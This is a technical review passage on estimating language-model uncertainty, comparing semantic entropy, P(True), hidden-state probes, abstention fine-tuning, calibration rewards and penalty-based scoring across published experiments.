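Semantic entropy did better in every row, but its average lead over P(True) was about 0.20 for the Llama model and only 0.03 for the larger Mistral model. Farquhar and colleagues had already noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and suggested that it might catch up. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend, but the advantage of sampling over simply asking the model may well be smaller for the much larger models now in use.

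Llama 3.2 3B has an AUROC of 0.884 on trivia in one paper and 0.775 in the other. The two experiments may differ in their prompts, number of samples, and methods of grouping and marking answers, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers. *BEACON* reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, where its proposed detector reached 0.825. Comparing the 0.595 with results from other papers requires the same caution.

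### Arbitrary errors and consistent ones

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects confabulations. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception, because its reasoning fails systematically, or because training rewarded it for misleading people.

The AUROC figures in "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" count every kind of error, including consistent ones that the method was never meant to catch. The paper therefore describes them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. It also argues that confabulations must be one of the main kinds of error, because semantic entropy beat the correctness probe even though a probe can learn to spot other kinds. I find this second argument weaker, since a probe trained on 400 questions might lose because it is a poor detector,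 whatever the mix of errors.

How much the limitation matters depends on the model. Mudgal (2026) found in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that Gemma 3 1B gave consistent but incorrect answers, with semantic entropy near zero on all five sets of questions. Tan and colleagues found that larger models' errors are more often consistent, so the limitation matters more for them.

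High semantic entropy can also mislead, because a question may have several adequate answers or none. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate uncertainty caused by the question from uncertainty caused by the model's ignorance.

### Confident tokens, scattered answers

A model can assign high probability to almost every token it writes and still give different answers from one run to the next. Suppose it writes a 50-token explanation in which the preceding text almost completely determines 49 of the tokens, and the remaining token determines which of four equally likely answers it gives. The entropy at that token is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, but the average over all 50 tokens is only about 0.03, which hides the uncertainty about the answer. With enough samples, the explanations would divide about equally among the four answers, and semantic entropy would be close to 1.39.

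Mudgal reports an extreme case of this in models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, average token entropy was below 0.007 nats for both right and wrong answers. On one multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 nats. Five further samples were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats.

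Averaging can't explain that example. Mudgal's explanation is that small models skip the reasoning and give a short answer whose tokens each have a probability above 0.999. But if a five-token answer had such probabilities, a new sample would differ from it less than 1% of the time, and three of the five samples here differed. Perhaps the samples were longer responses from which the software extracted a letter, or came from a different prompt. Mudgal does not resolve this, so the finding that token entropy is "blind" in small models needs checking.

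Mudgal used semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. Accuracy rose by up to 50 percentage points in tests of 20 to 50 questions each. Some of that gain would come from passing questions to a better model, however they were chosen. Of the seven approaches compared, this one was the most accurate in 13 of the 35 combinations, and the small model alone was the most accurate in 11.

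### When the software groups answers wrongly

Semantic entropy depends on how the software groups answers by meaning. Splitting answers that mean the same thing overstates uncertainty, and merging answers that differ in meaning understates it. In an example of wrongful splitting from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and reported a confabulation, even though the model's answer was correct.

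A looser rule would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same group. Farquhar and colleagues used one for the biographies, treating two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. But this rule could also group "1 October 1998" with "3 March 1998" if "1998" came first, because the software compares each new answer only with the first member of a group. Strict entailment avoids this problem, at least when the entailment judgements are right.

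Those judgements are mostly right. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that DeBERTa's judgements were correct 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on questions about a passage. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which newer language-model judges were about 94% accurate, with most errors coming from wordy refusals that the judges failed to group together.

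For very short answers, judging entailment may not be worth doing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared it with checking whether two answers match after standardising their spelling and format. On two sets of factual questions, grouping by entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In a check of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. That model was small, so a better one might reverse the result.

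Sometimes there is no single correct grouping. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, makes this point about its own method. Its prompt tells a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, but also to separate answers that recommend different drugs, so answers that recommend two drugs from the same class could be grouped or separated. Whether the difference matters depends on what the person asking needs to know, as it does with a date and a year.

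### The cost of sampling and how to reduce it

Sampling ten times means generating ten more answers for every question and then comparing them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs an entailment check in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues argue that the comparisons add little computation, because the model that makes them, DeBERTa, is much smaller than the model under test and most answers fall into a few groups. That argument is weaker when a large commercial model judges entailment. In one of Mudgal's typical setups, a question took about 640 tokens instead of 30 to 120. The higher figure includes five samples and, for some questions, an answer from the larger model.

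Five samples may be enough for ranking answers. *Anchor and Check* found that ten gave no better results on three models. However, the entropy values depend strongly on the number of samples. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured the semantic entropy of formal descriptions of programming tasks. Converted to nats, the average was 1.00 with 5 samples, 1.97 with 30 and 2.20 with 50. With five samples, entropy can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and rare meanings usually don't appear. A threshold chosen for ten samples should therefore not be reused for five.

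The discrete formula is especially crude with two samples, where it can give only 0 or 0.69. Ciosek and colleagues replace it with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about how the model's answers divide among meanings and updates it with each sample. If there are K possible meanings and c_j of N samples have meaning j, the expected probability of that meaning is

(c_j + α) / (N + Kα)

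where α sets the strength of the prior. The estimator averages entropy over all the distributions that remain plausible. With three possible meanings and α = 1, two matching samples give an expected entropy of 0.78 and ten matching samples give 0.47. The discrete formula would give 0 both times, as if two matching samples were as convincing as ten.

The full method also uses token probabilities. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 0.97, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.97, so entropy must be low even without other answers to compare. Since K is unknown in practice, Ciosek and colleagues estimate how many meanings to expect from 200 separate prompts, whose answers don't need to be marked for correctness. The software can keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. On average, this matched the AUROC of the earlier estimators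 with 59% as many samples. The gains were largest with very few samples. With two samples, AUROC on trivia for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.768, compared with 0.699 for the discrete formula. With five, the figures were 0.792 and 0.775.

Similar ideas reduce the computation needed for self-consistency voting. *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) first has the model give several quick answers without reasoning. If their entropy is below a tenth of its maximum, the model reasons through the problem once. If it is below a third, the model generates half the full number of samples, and otherwise it generates all of them. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program, and can stop there if the two answers agree. Agreement between different methods should be stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method, because an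 arithmetic slip in the written solution is unlikely to recur in the program. But if the model has misunderstood the problem, both solutions can be wrong in the same way.

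## Predicting the sampling result from hidden states, and combining the two signals

Sampling-consistency checks require several answers to every new question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training a probe to predict from the model's hidden states whether semantic entropy would be high. To train the probe, they sampled answers to a set of questions and computed the semantic entropy for each question. The trained probe needs no extra answers to new questions. Unlike a correctness probe, it can also be trained without reference answers, because semantic entropy depends only on how much the samples disagree.

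### Training a semantic entropy probe

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one greedy answer and stored its hidden states. They then drew ten answers at temperature 1 and computed the discrete version of semantic entropy, which uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. The formula printed in the paper instead divides the size of each group by the number of groups, which must be a mistake. It would give the three groups of rodeo answers (five for Texas, three for Oklahoma, two for Idaho) "probabilities" of 1.67, 1 and 0.67. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, divides by the number of samples.

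The next step was to label each question as having high or low entropy. Kossen and colleagues chose the threshold that makes the values on each side as similar as possible, by minimising

Σ_low (H_j − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H_j − mean_high)²

Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.03 and 2.30 nats. A threshold between 0 and 0.33 gives a total squared error of 1.99, one between 0.33 and 1.03 gives 0.86, and one between 1.03 and 2.30 gives 0.55. The last threshold gives the smallest error, so the rodeo question, at 1.03, would count as low. The label depends on the training set, and the same question might count as high among questions with mostly lower entropies. The exact rule seems to matter little, since splitting the questions in half worked almost as well.

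The probe is a logistic regression that outputs the probability that entropy is high. Kossen and colleagues trained one version on the hidden state at the last token of the question and another on the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The question-only version takes less compute, and a system could use it to abstain before writing anything. They used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers.

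### How well the probes predict entropy and errors

Kossen and colleagues tested five models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about trivia, Wikipedia facts and life sciences, and on questions from Google searches. For short answers, the probes on later layers predicted whether entropy was high, with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes that used only the question did slightly worse.

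Some of the highest figures are less impressive than they look because the life-science collection has many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe can do well by recognising the form of the question.

Kossen and colleagues found better evidence that the probes track the model's uncertainty when they placed a passage containing the answer before each trivia question. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had never trained on questions with passages. P(IK) responded similarly when Kadavath and colleagues added Wikipedia articles. In both experiments, the scores might partly reflect the mere presence of a relevant passage.

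Kossen and colleagues also trained correctness probes on the same number of examples to compare the two kinds of probe as error detectors. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the two did about equally well, even though the semantic entropy probes were trained without labels showing which answers were right. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probe to 2.8 points in favour of the semantic entropy probe.

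On datasets the probes were not trained on, the semantic entropy probe outperformed the other probe in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The largest lead was for Mistral 7B, and the lead for Llama 3 70B was 6.2 points. Full sampling did better than either probe, but it required generating ten more answers per question.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. In support, they found that probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness. They also suggest that a correctness probe may learn shortcuts specific to one dataset, such as which of its topics the model is bad at. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that when they trained models to predict their own accuracy, the trained confidence mostly tracked consistency on unfamiliar questions. A probe meant for such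 questions may therefore lose little if it is trained on consistency from the start.

The choice of training data probably accounts for part of the gap. Kossen and colleagues' averages come from probes that were each trained on a single dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that correctness probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets, excluding the one used for testing, raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models but barely helped three older GPT-2 models. Semantic entropy probes, which Cho and colleagues did not include in this test, might lose some or all of their lead if both kinds of probe were trained on a broad mix of questions.

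### What P(IK) and semantic entropy have in common

P(IK) and semantic entropy both depend on how a model's answers divide into groups that share a meaning. Let p_1 to p_M be the probabilities of the groups, and let p_c be the probability of the group that contains the right answer. The training target for P(IK) is p_c. Semantic entropy depends on all the probabilities, but not on which group is right.

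The relation between them is easier to see after splitting the entropy into two parts:

H = h(p_c) + (1 − p_c) · H_wrong

Here h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be right or wrong, and H_wrong is the entropy among the wrong answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. P(IK) estimates p_c, which appears in both parts, but h(p_c) is the same when p_c is 0.1 as when it is 0.9. So if there is only one possible wrong answer, H_wrong is zero and the entropy is the same whether the model is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

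Four possible sets of ten samples show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Ten sampled answers | Share correct (target for P(IK)) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten right answers | 1 | 0 |
| Ten identical wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Six right answers and four different wrong ones | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Six identical wrong answers, plus four answers that all differ, one of them right | 0.1 | 1.23 |

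In both sets with an entropy of 1.23, one group has six samples and four groups have one each, so the calculation is the same:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23 nats

Semantic entropy can also distinguish cases that have the same P(IK) target. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0 and ten different wrong answers have an entropy of 2.30, but the P(IK) target is 0 in both cases.

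Correctness probes usually learn from one graded answer per question, which the model generates at a low temperature. That answer tends to come from the largest group of sampled answers. It would probably be right if six of ten samples are right, and wrong if six give the same wrong answer. The probe would then learn opposite labels for two questions with the same semantic entropy.

Semantic entropy can nevertheless detect errors well, because low entropy means that one answer dominates. If the entropy is H nats, the largest group of answers has a probability of at least e^(−H), which is 72% for an entropy of 0.33 nats. How well semantic entropy detects errors depends on how often the dominant answer is right, which varies with the model and the question.

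### Comparing the signals on the same questions

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* compares both signals on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections, covering trivia, life sciences and medicine. For each collection, the experimenters used 700 questions to train the probes, 150 to set thresholds and 150 for testing. Both kinds of probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. These are the AUROCs on trivia:

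| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy and correctness probe combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy was the better detector for Llama and Ministral, the correctness probe was better for Qwen, and the two tied for Gemma. With only 150 test questions, each figure is uncertain by 2 to 5 points, so the Qwen result is at most weak evidence that the probe is better for that model.

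The semantic entropy probe did worse than full sampling for every model, though only negligibly for Gemma. Averaged over the four models, the probe's AUROC was lower by about 8 points on trivia, 4 on life sciences and 9 on medicine. Kossen and colleagues had found that semantic entropy probes and correctness probes did about equally well on familiar data, but here the correctness probe did better on average for trivia and medicine.

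The rankings of questions by semantic entropy and by the correctness probe were only moderately correlated, with coefficients from 0.34 for Gemma to 0.54 for Qwen. Noise in the probe must account for some of the disagreement, but the results for Qwen also show a systematic difference. A large share of Qwen's trivia answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and these included both right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy cannot separate the two in this group, because ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten right ones. The correctness probe gave these answers a wide range of scores, and the wrong ones often received higher risk scores.

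Confidently wrong answers are therefore detectable at least some of the time, but the probe's success does not show why. The probe might be detecting something about the model's knowledge, or only the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

### When only a few errors are acceptable

A cluster of answers with zero entropy is a particular problem for a system that must keep its error rate low. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its risk score is below a threshold. The operator sets a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and uses questions with graded answers to find the highest threshold that stays within it.

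Suppose 60 out of 150 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those 60 are wrong. An entropy threshold can only accept or reject all 60 together, so even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers has an error rate of 20%. A correctness probe gives the 60 answers different scores, so the operator can accept some and reject others.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* calls this limit a risk floor and gives Ministral's results on life sciences as an example. With entropy-based scores, the error rate could not fall below 15% unless the system abstained on nearly everything. When the target error rates were strict, the actual error rate was well above them. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor and brought the error rates closer to the targets.

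AUROC did not show this improvement. It fell from 0.811 for semantic entropy alone to 0.791 for the combination, because it compares every right answer with every wrong one, including many answers that a cautious system would never accept. However, the evidence for the improvement is not strong. Averaged over target error rates from 5% to 30%, the actual error rate missed the target by 7.1 percentage points with semantic entropy and 6.1 with the combination, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Any real benefit for this model is mostly at the lowest target error rates.

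### Combining the two signals

In these experiments, a second logistic regression combines the two signals. Its only inputs are the semantic entropy and the correctness probe's error probability, and it learns how much weight to give each. For Qwen on trivia, it raised AUROC to 0.910, above either signal alone. It also beat both signals for Gemma.

Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in five of the 12 combinations of model and question collection and lowered it in seven. All five improvements were for Qwen or Gemma. The largest loss was for Ministral on medical questions, where AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628. For semantic entropy, the paper's results for individual models don't support its description of the gains from combining as consistent.

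A likely cause is that the experimenters trained the second regression on the same 700 questions as the correctness probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit its training questions much better than new ones, which would lead the second regression to give its predictions too much weight. The paper acknowledges this and describes the resulting bias as mild. For Ministral, the correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.569 on new medical questions, so overweighting it would have made the combined predictions considerably worse. Training the second regression on questions that the probe had not seen would avoid the problem.

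Combining the two signals helped more reliably when the entropy signal came from a semantic entropy probe. Adding the correctness probe to it raised AUROC in nine of the 12 cases, but the average gain over the correctness probe alone was only about one point. This version needs no sampling in use, but training it takes a lot of preparation because it requires both marked answers and repeated samples.

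Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy also had mixed effects on meeting a target error rate. It reduced the average miss from 21.5 points to 5.7 for Gemma on trivia, but increased it from 19.7 points to 38.9 for Qwen on life sciences. Large misses are hard to interpret because a system that abstains on every question is scored as having the model's full error rate.

### A test made of misconceptions

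TruthfulQA, which includes the question about cracking knuckles, is hard for semantic entropy because it targets errors that models make confidently. Cho and colleagues drew five samples per question at temperature 0.7 and found an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

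The average entropy was 0.060 nats for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. If one of five samples differs in meaning from the rest, the discrete entropy is already 0.50 nats, so all five samples must have agreed for at least three quarters of the wrong answers. A detector based on disagreement can't flag those answers, though sampling at temperature 1 might have produced more variety.

The comparison also favours the probes. Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers themselves and took the hidden state at the end of each one, so the probes classified answers that were already written. Predicting whether the model will give a wrong answer is a different task. Semantic entropy produces one score per question, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one supplied for the same question. The probes' results of 0.77 to 0.92 show that hidden states contain information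 about whether a given answer is a misconception, but not how well the same probes would detect errors in answers the model writes itself.

P(True), where the model judges a proposed answer, also did poorly on misconceptions. For Qwen2 7B, its AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA but 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets. A simple classifier based on hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97 on those three sets. Cho and colleagues conclude that the advantage of hidden states over the model's output is specific to misconceptions.

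Consistent errors also seem to be difficult for detectors in general. Tan and colleagues tested four detection methods, not all of them based on consistency, and all four had clear limitations on these errors. Detection improved when they used a probe that draws on a second model. Training a detector on correctness can help it catch confidently wrong answers, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Why the rankings disagree

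In the 2024 *Nature* experiment, semantic entropy was about ten AUROC points ahead of a correctness probe. The results for Qwen and for TruthfulQA point the other way. One reason could be the mix of errors, since AUROC pools them all. If a fraction f of the errors are consistent,

AUROC = (1 − f) · A_arbitrary + f · A_consistent

where A_arbitrary and A_consistent are the AUROCs for each kind of error. Suppose semantic entropy reaches 0.95 on arbitrary errors. Consistent errors have an entropy of zero, so they tie with right answers that also have zero entropy and look safer than all the other right answers. A tie counts as half, so if 70% of right answers have zero entropy, A_consistent is 0.35. Overall AUROC is then 0.89 if 10% of errors are consistent, but 0.59 if 60% are. The figures are invented, but they show how the same detector could do very well on one collection and poorly on another.

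The best method also differed among Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, even though they are fairly similar in size and answered the same trivia questions. It isn't clear why Qwen so often gave ten answers with the same meaning. One plausible explanation is that post-training made its answers less varied, but the experiment did not test this.

The correctness probe was also trained on fewer marked questions in the *Nature* experiment (400 per collection) than in the later comparison (700). Cho and colleagues measured the effect of more labels on TruthfulQA with a simple rule that classifies an answer by whether its hidden state is closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones. For Qwen2 7B, AUROC rose from 0.78 with 25 labels to 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough when the test questions resemble the training questions. When they don't,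 more labels of the same kind may not help, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found when they trained on trivia and tested on maths problems.

Someone choosing a detector would probably benefit most from a few hundred answers by the intended model to the intended kind of question, each marked right or wrong. These can train a correctness probe and, if some are held out, show how many of the model's errors are confident. Without such answers, semantic entropy is the safer choice if the budget allows repeated sampling. If it doesn't, a semantic entropy probe is a substitute that uses less compute but is somewhat less accurate.

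### Estimating confidence without labels or sampling

A model can also estimate its confidence before answering without training on marked answers or repeated samples. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2025) describes a method called Internal Confidence, which prompts the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately. The method then reads the probability of "Yes" without generating any text.

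The probability of "Yes" normally comes from the last layer at the last token. Chen and Varoquaux also compute it at earlier layers, and at each token after the question, by applying the model's final output step to those hidden states. They then take a weighted average over layers and tokens, with weights proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the last layer or the last token. The last layer gets a weight of about 0.72, the one before it about 0.27, and the rest almost nothing. The weights for tokens are similar, so the ordinary probability of "Yes" makes up about half of the final score.

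Chen and Varoquaux tested the method on trivia, school science questions and maths word problems, counting a question as known if the model's greedy answer was right. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Ordinary probability of "Yes" | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.600 | 0.624 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.596 | 0.656 |

Averaging helped the two larger models but not the smallest. All of the scores are low, and on trivia alone, Internal Confidence had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.69. The correctness probes in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reached 0.75 to 0.89 on trivia, also before the model answered. This comparison is rough because the models and the marking of answers differ, and Chen and Varoquaux did not test a trained probe or semantic entropy. Still, it suggests that training a probe on marked answers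 predicts correctness considerably better than simply asking the model.

Even a weak score can reduce computation. Chen and Varoquaux used Internal Confidence to decide when Phi-3 should consult search results or pass a trivia question to Llama. With a suitable threshold, the system could skip some of these steps without losing accuracy.

On maths problems, a score that involves no self-assessment did better than Internal Confidence for all three models. It adds up how improbable each token of the question is under the model's probabilities, so long or unusually worded questions score higher. Its AUROC was 0.636 for Phi-3, 0.661 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen, compared with 0.572, 0.629 and 0.627 for Internal Confidence. Longer word problems often need more steps, so question length may account for much of this result.

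## Models trained to say "I don't know"

Chatbot users usually see only the model's reply, so a risk score is useful only if the software acts on it. Developers can instead train the model to express its uncertainty in words. This training needs examples or rewards that indicate when "I don't know" is the right reply. Developers can base these on reference answers, disagreement among sampled answers, or both.

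### Relabelling the questions a model fails

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning is one cause of false answers. It trains a model to give the reference answer to every question, including those whose answers it never learned in pretraining, and so teaches the model to guess.

In R-Tuning, the model first answers every training question once, and a program compares its answers with the reference answers. Each training example consists of the question, the reference answer, the follow-up question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and a reply. The reply is "I am sure" if the model's first answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual. If a model had answered "Texas" to the rodeo question, its training example would contain the right answer, Idaho, and the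 reply "I am unsure".

A simpler variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses "I don't know" as the target for questions outside the model's knowledge.

Judging from a single answer whether a model knows something makes the labels noisy, because if the model is right on four attempts out of ten, the label depends on luck. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) describes two other methods, one by Cheng and colleagues (2024), that sample several answers and train the model to abstain when the share of correct ones falls below a threshold. P(IK) is trained to predict that same share, which these methods turn into a yes-or-no decision. All of these methods need reference answers.

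R-Tuning's results were uneven. Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and computed average precision, which rises when a model gets more answers right and when it is more confident in the right ones. On exam questions from subjects outside the training set, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. On factual questions from unfamiliar domains, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning.

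### Disagreement as the teacher

Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the "unsure" questions without checking any answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, computed the entropy of the answers, and labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". Always labelling half the questions "unsure" is a weakness because, if a model knows the answers to 90 out of 100 questions, it knows at least 40 of the 50 labelled "unsure".

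This version also treats differently worded answers as different, even when they mean the same thing. Tjandra and colleagues avoided this by using semantic entropy. For each training question, they had Llama 3 8B write one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1. If the semantic entropy of the ten was above a threshold, the training target became "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target was the answer written at temperature 0.1.

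Suppose the threshold is 0.75 nats. The rodeo question has an entropy of 1.03, so its training target becomes "I don't know the answer." If a model says all ten times that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the entropy is 0 and the training target is that false claim. R-Tuning would have labelled the question "unsure". Entropy-based relabelling therefore can't teach a model to abstain where it is confidently wrong, and it may reinforce those errors.

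The relabelling needs no reference answers, but Tjandra and colleagues used them to choose the threshold. They trained models with nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25 nats and kept the threshold that did best on validation questions.

To compare models, they needed a score that penalises both wrong answers and needless refusals. If a model gets C questions right and I wrong out of D, and abstains on the rest, its accuracy-engagement distance is

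AED = √( (I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²) )

Lower is better. A model that answers all of 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy scores 0.30. One that answers only ten of them, with the same accuracy, scores 0.71, which is also the score for refusing everything. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

| Test questions | Original model | R-Tuning | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
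| Familiar dataset, full-sentence answers | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Familiar dataset, short answers | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| New dataset, full-sentence answers | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| New dataset, short answers | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

Training with semantic entropy gave the best result in every row, but it improved on the original model by only 0.016 to 0.052. The paper's headline claim is that it reduces "hallucination rates" by up to 30.1%, but that figure is the difference in AED between another training method (0.521) and semantic entropy (0.364), and the other method had made the model worse than no training.

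The gain also depended on grouping the answers accurately by meaning. The table's figures were obtained with a 70-billion-parameter model doing the grouping. With the much smaller DeBERTa, the scores for full-sentence answers were 0.411 and 0.432, both worse than the original model's.

Even so, entropy did better than correctness as a training signal. Kossen and colleagues had found the same for probes on unfamiliar data, and their explanation may apply here.

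### Rewarding calibrated confidence

"I don't know" is all or nothing, but a model can also learn to state a probability. One common reward in reinforcement learning uses the Brier score. If the model states a probability u that its answer is wrong, it receives

R = 1 − (u − y)²

where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the answer is in fact wrong with probability q. The expected reward is 1 − q(1 − u)² − (1 − q)u², and setting its derivative to zero gives u = q. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. This reward requires a reference answer for every training question.

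Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced most of those labels with a measure of disagreement. They sampled several answers to each question, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and built a matrix of the similarities between the vectors. With the matrix's eigenvalues λ_i scaled to sum to 1, the von Neumann entropy is

H = −Σ λ_i ln λ_i

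Ten answers with identical vectors give one eigenvalue of 1 and an entropy of 0. Ten completely unrelated answers give ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and an entropy of 2.30, the same maximum as for semantic entropy. Partly similar answers, such as "1998" and "1 October 1998", give an entropy between these values, so the software doesn't need to sort answers into groups.

The next step converted each entropy into a probability of error, using a two-parameter curve fitted to held-out answers that another model had marked right or wrong. This step requires truth labels, but fitting two parameters takes far fewer of them than a full training set would. Finally, the model saw a question and its own answer, wrote a sentence or two about why the answer might be right or wrong, and stated a probability of error. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for stating a probability close to the one from the curve.

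Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on trivia and Google searches and compared the two rewards there and on the maths problems in GSM8K:

| Version of the model | Calibration error, familiar questions | AUROC, familiar questions | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with brief reasoning | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
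| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

Both rewards greatly improved the ranking of familiar answers, the Brier reward slightly more. The entropy-based reward produced better calibration. In theory, the Brier reward should also produce calibrated numbers, so its calibration error of 15.7% on familiar questions probably comes from the training process. Each answer gives the Brier reward a target of exactly 0 or 1, which is a noisier signal than a probability.

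The low calibration error on GSM8K is harder to interpret because the AUROC was only 0.667, so the model may have done little more than get the average error rate right. One test on one model can't show whether its estimate of that average would also be right on a task with a different error rate.

Calibration doesn't separate confidently wrong answers from consistent right ones either, because both have an entropy near zero and so get the same target.

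### Why guessing pays

Most training and testing of language models doesn't reward honesty about uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A model that developers select for high scores on such tests should therefore guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

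Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, abstaining is better below 50% confidence, and the 10% guess has an expected score of −0.8. With a penalty of three points the cutoff is 75%, and with nine points it is 90%. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes scoring of this kind, with one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty, and a negative score for an error.

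Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, show how much the scoring rule can matter. They come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

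The last two columns apply the formula to 100 questions. The older o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the order. The newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so with a one-point penalty it still scores below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model would have to guess. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Telling the model to answer only when it knows may not help. DeepSeek-V3 was given that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates.

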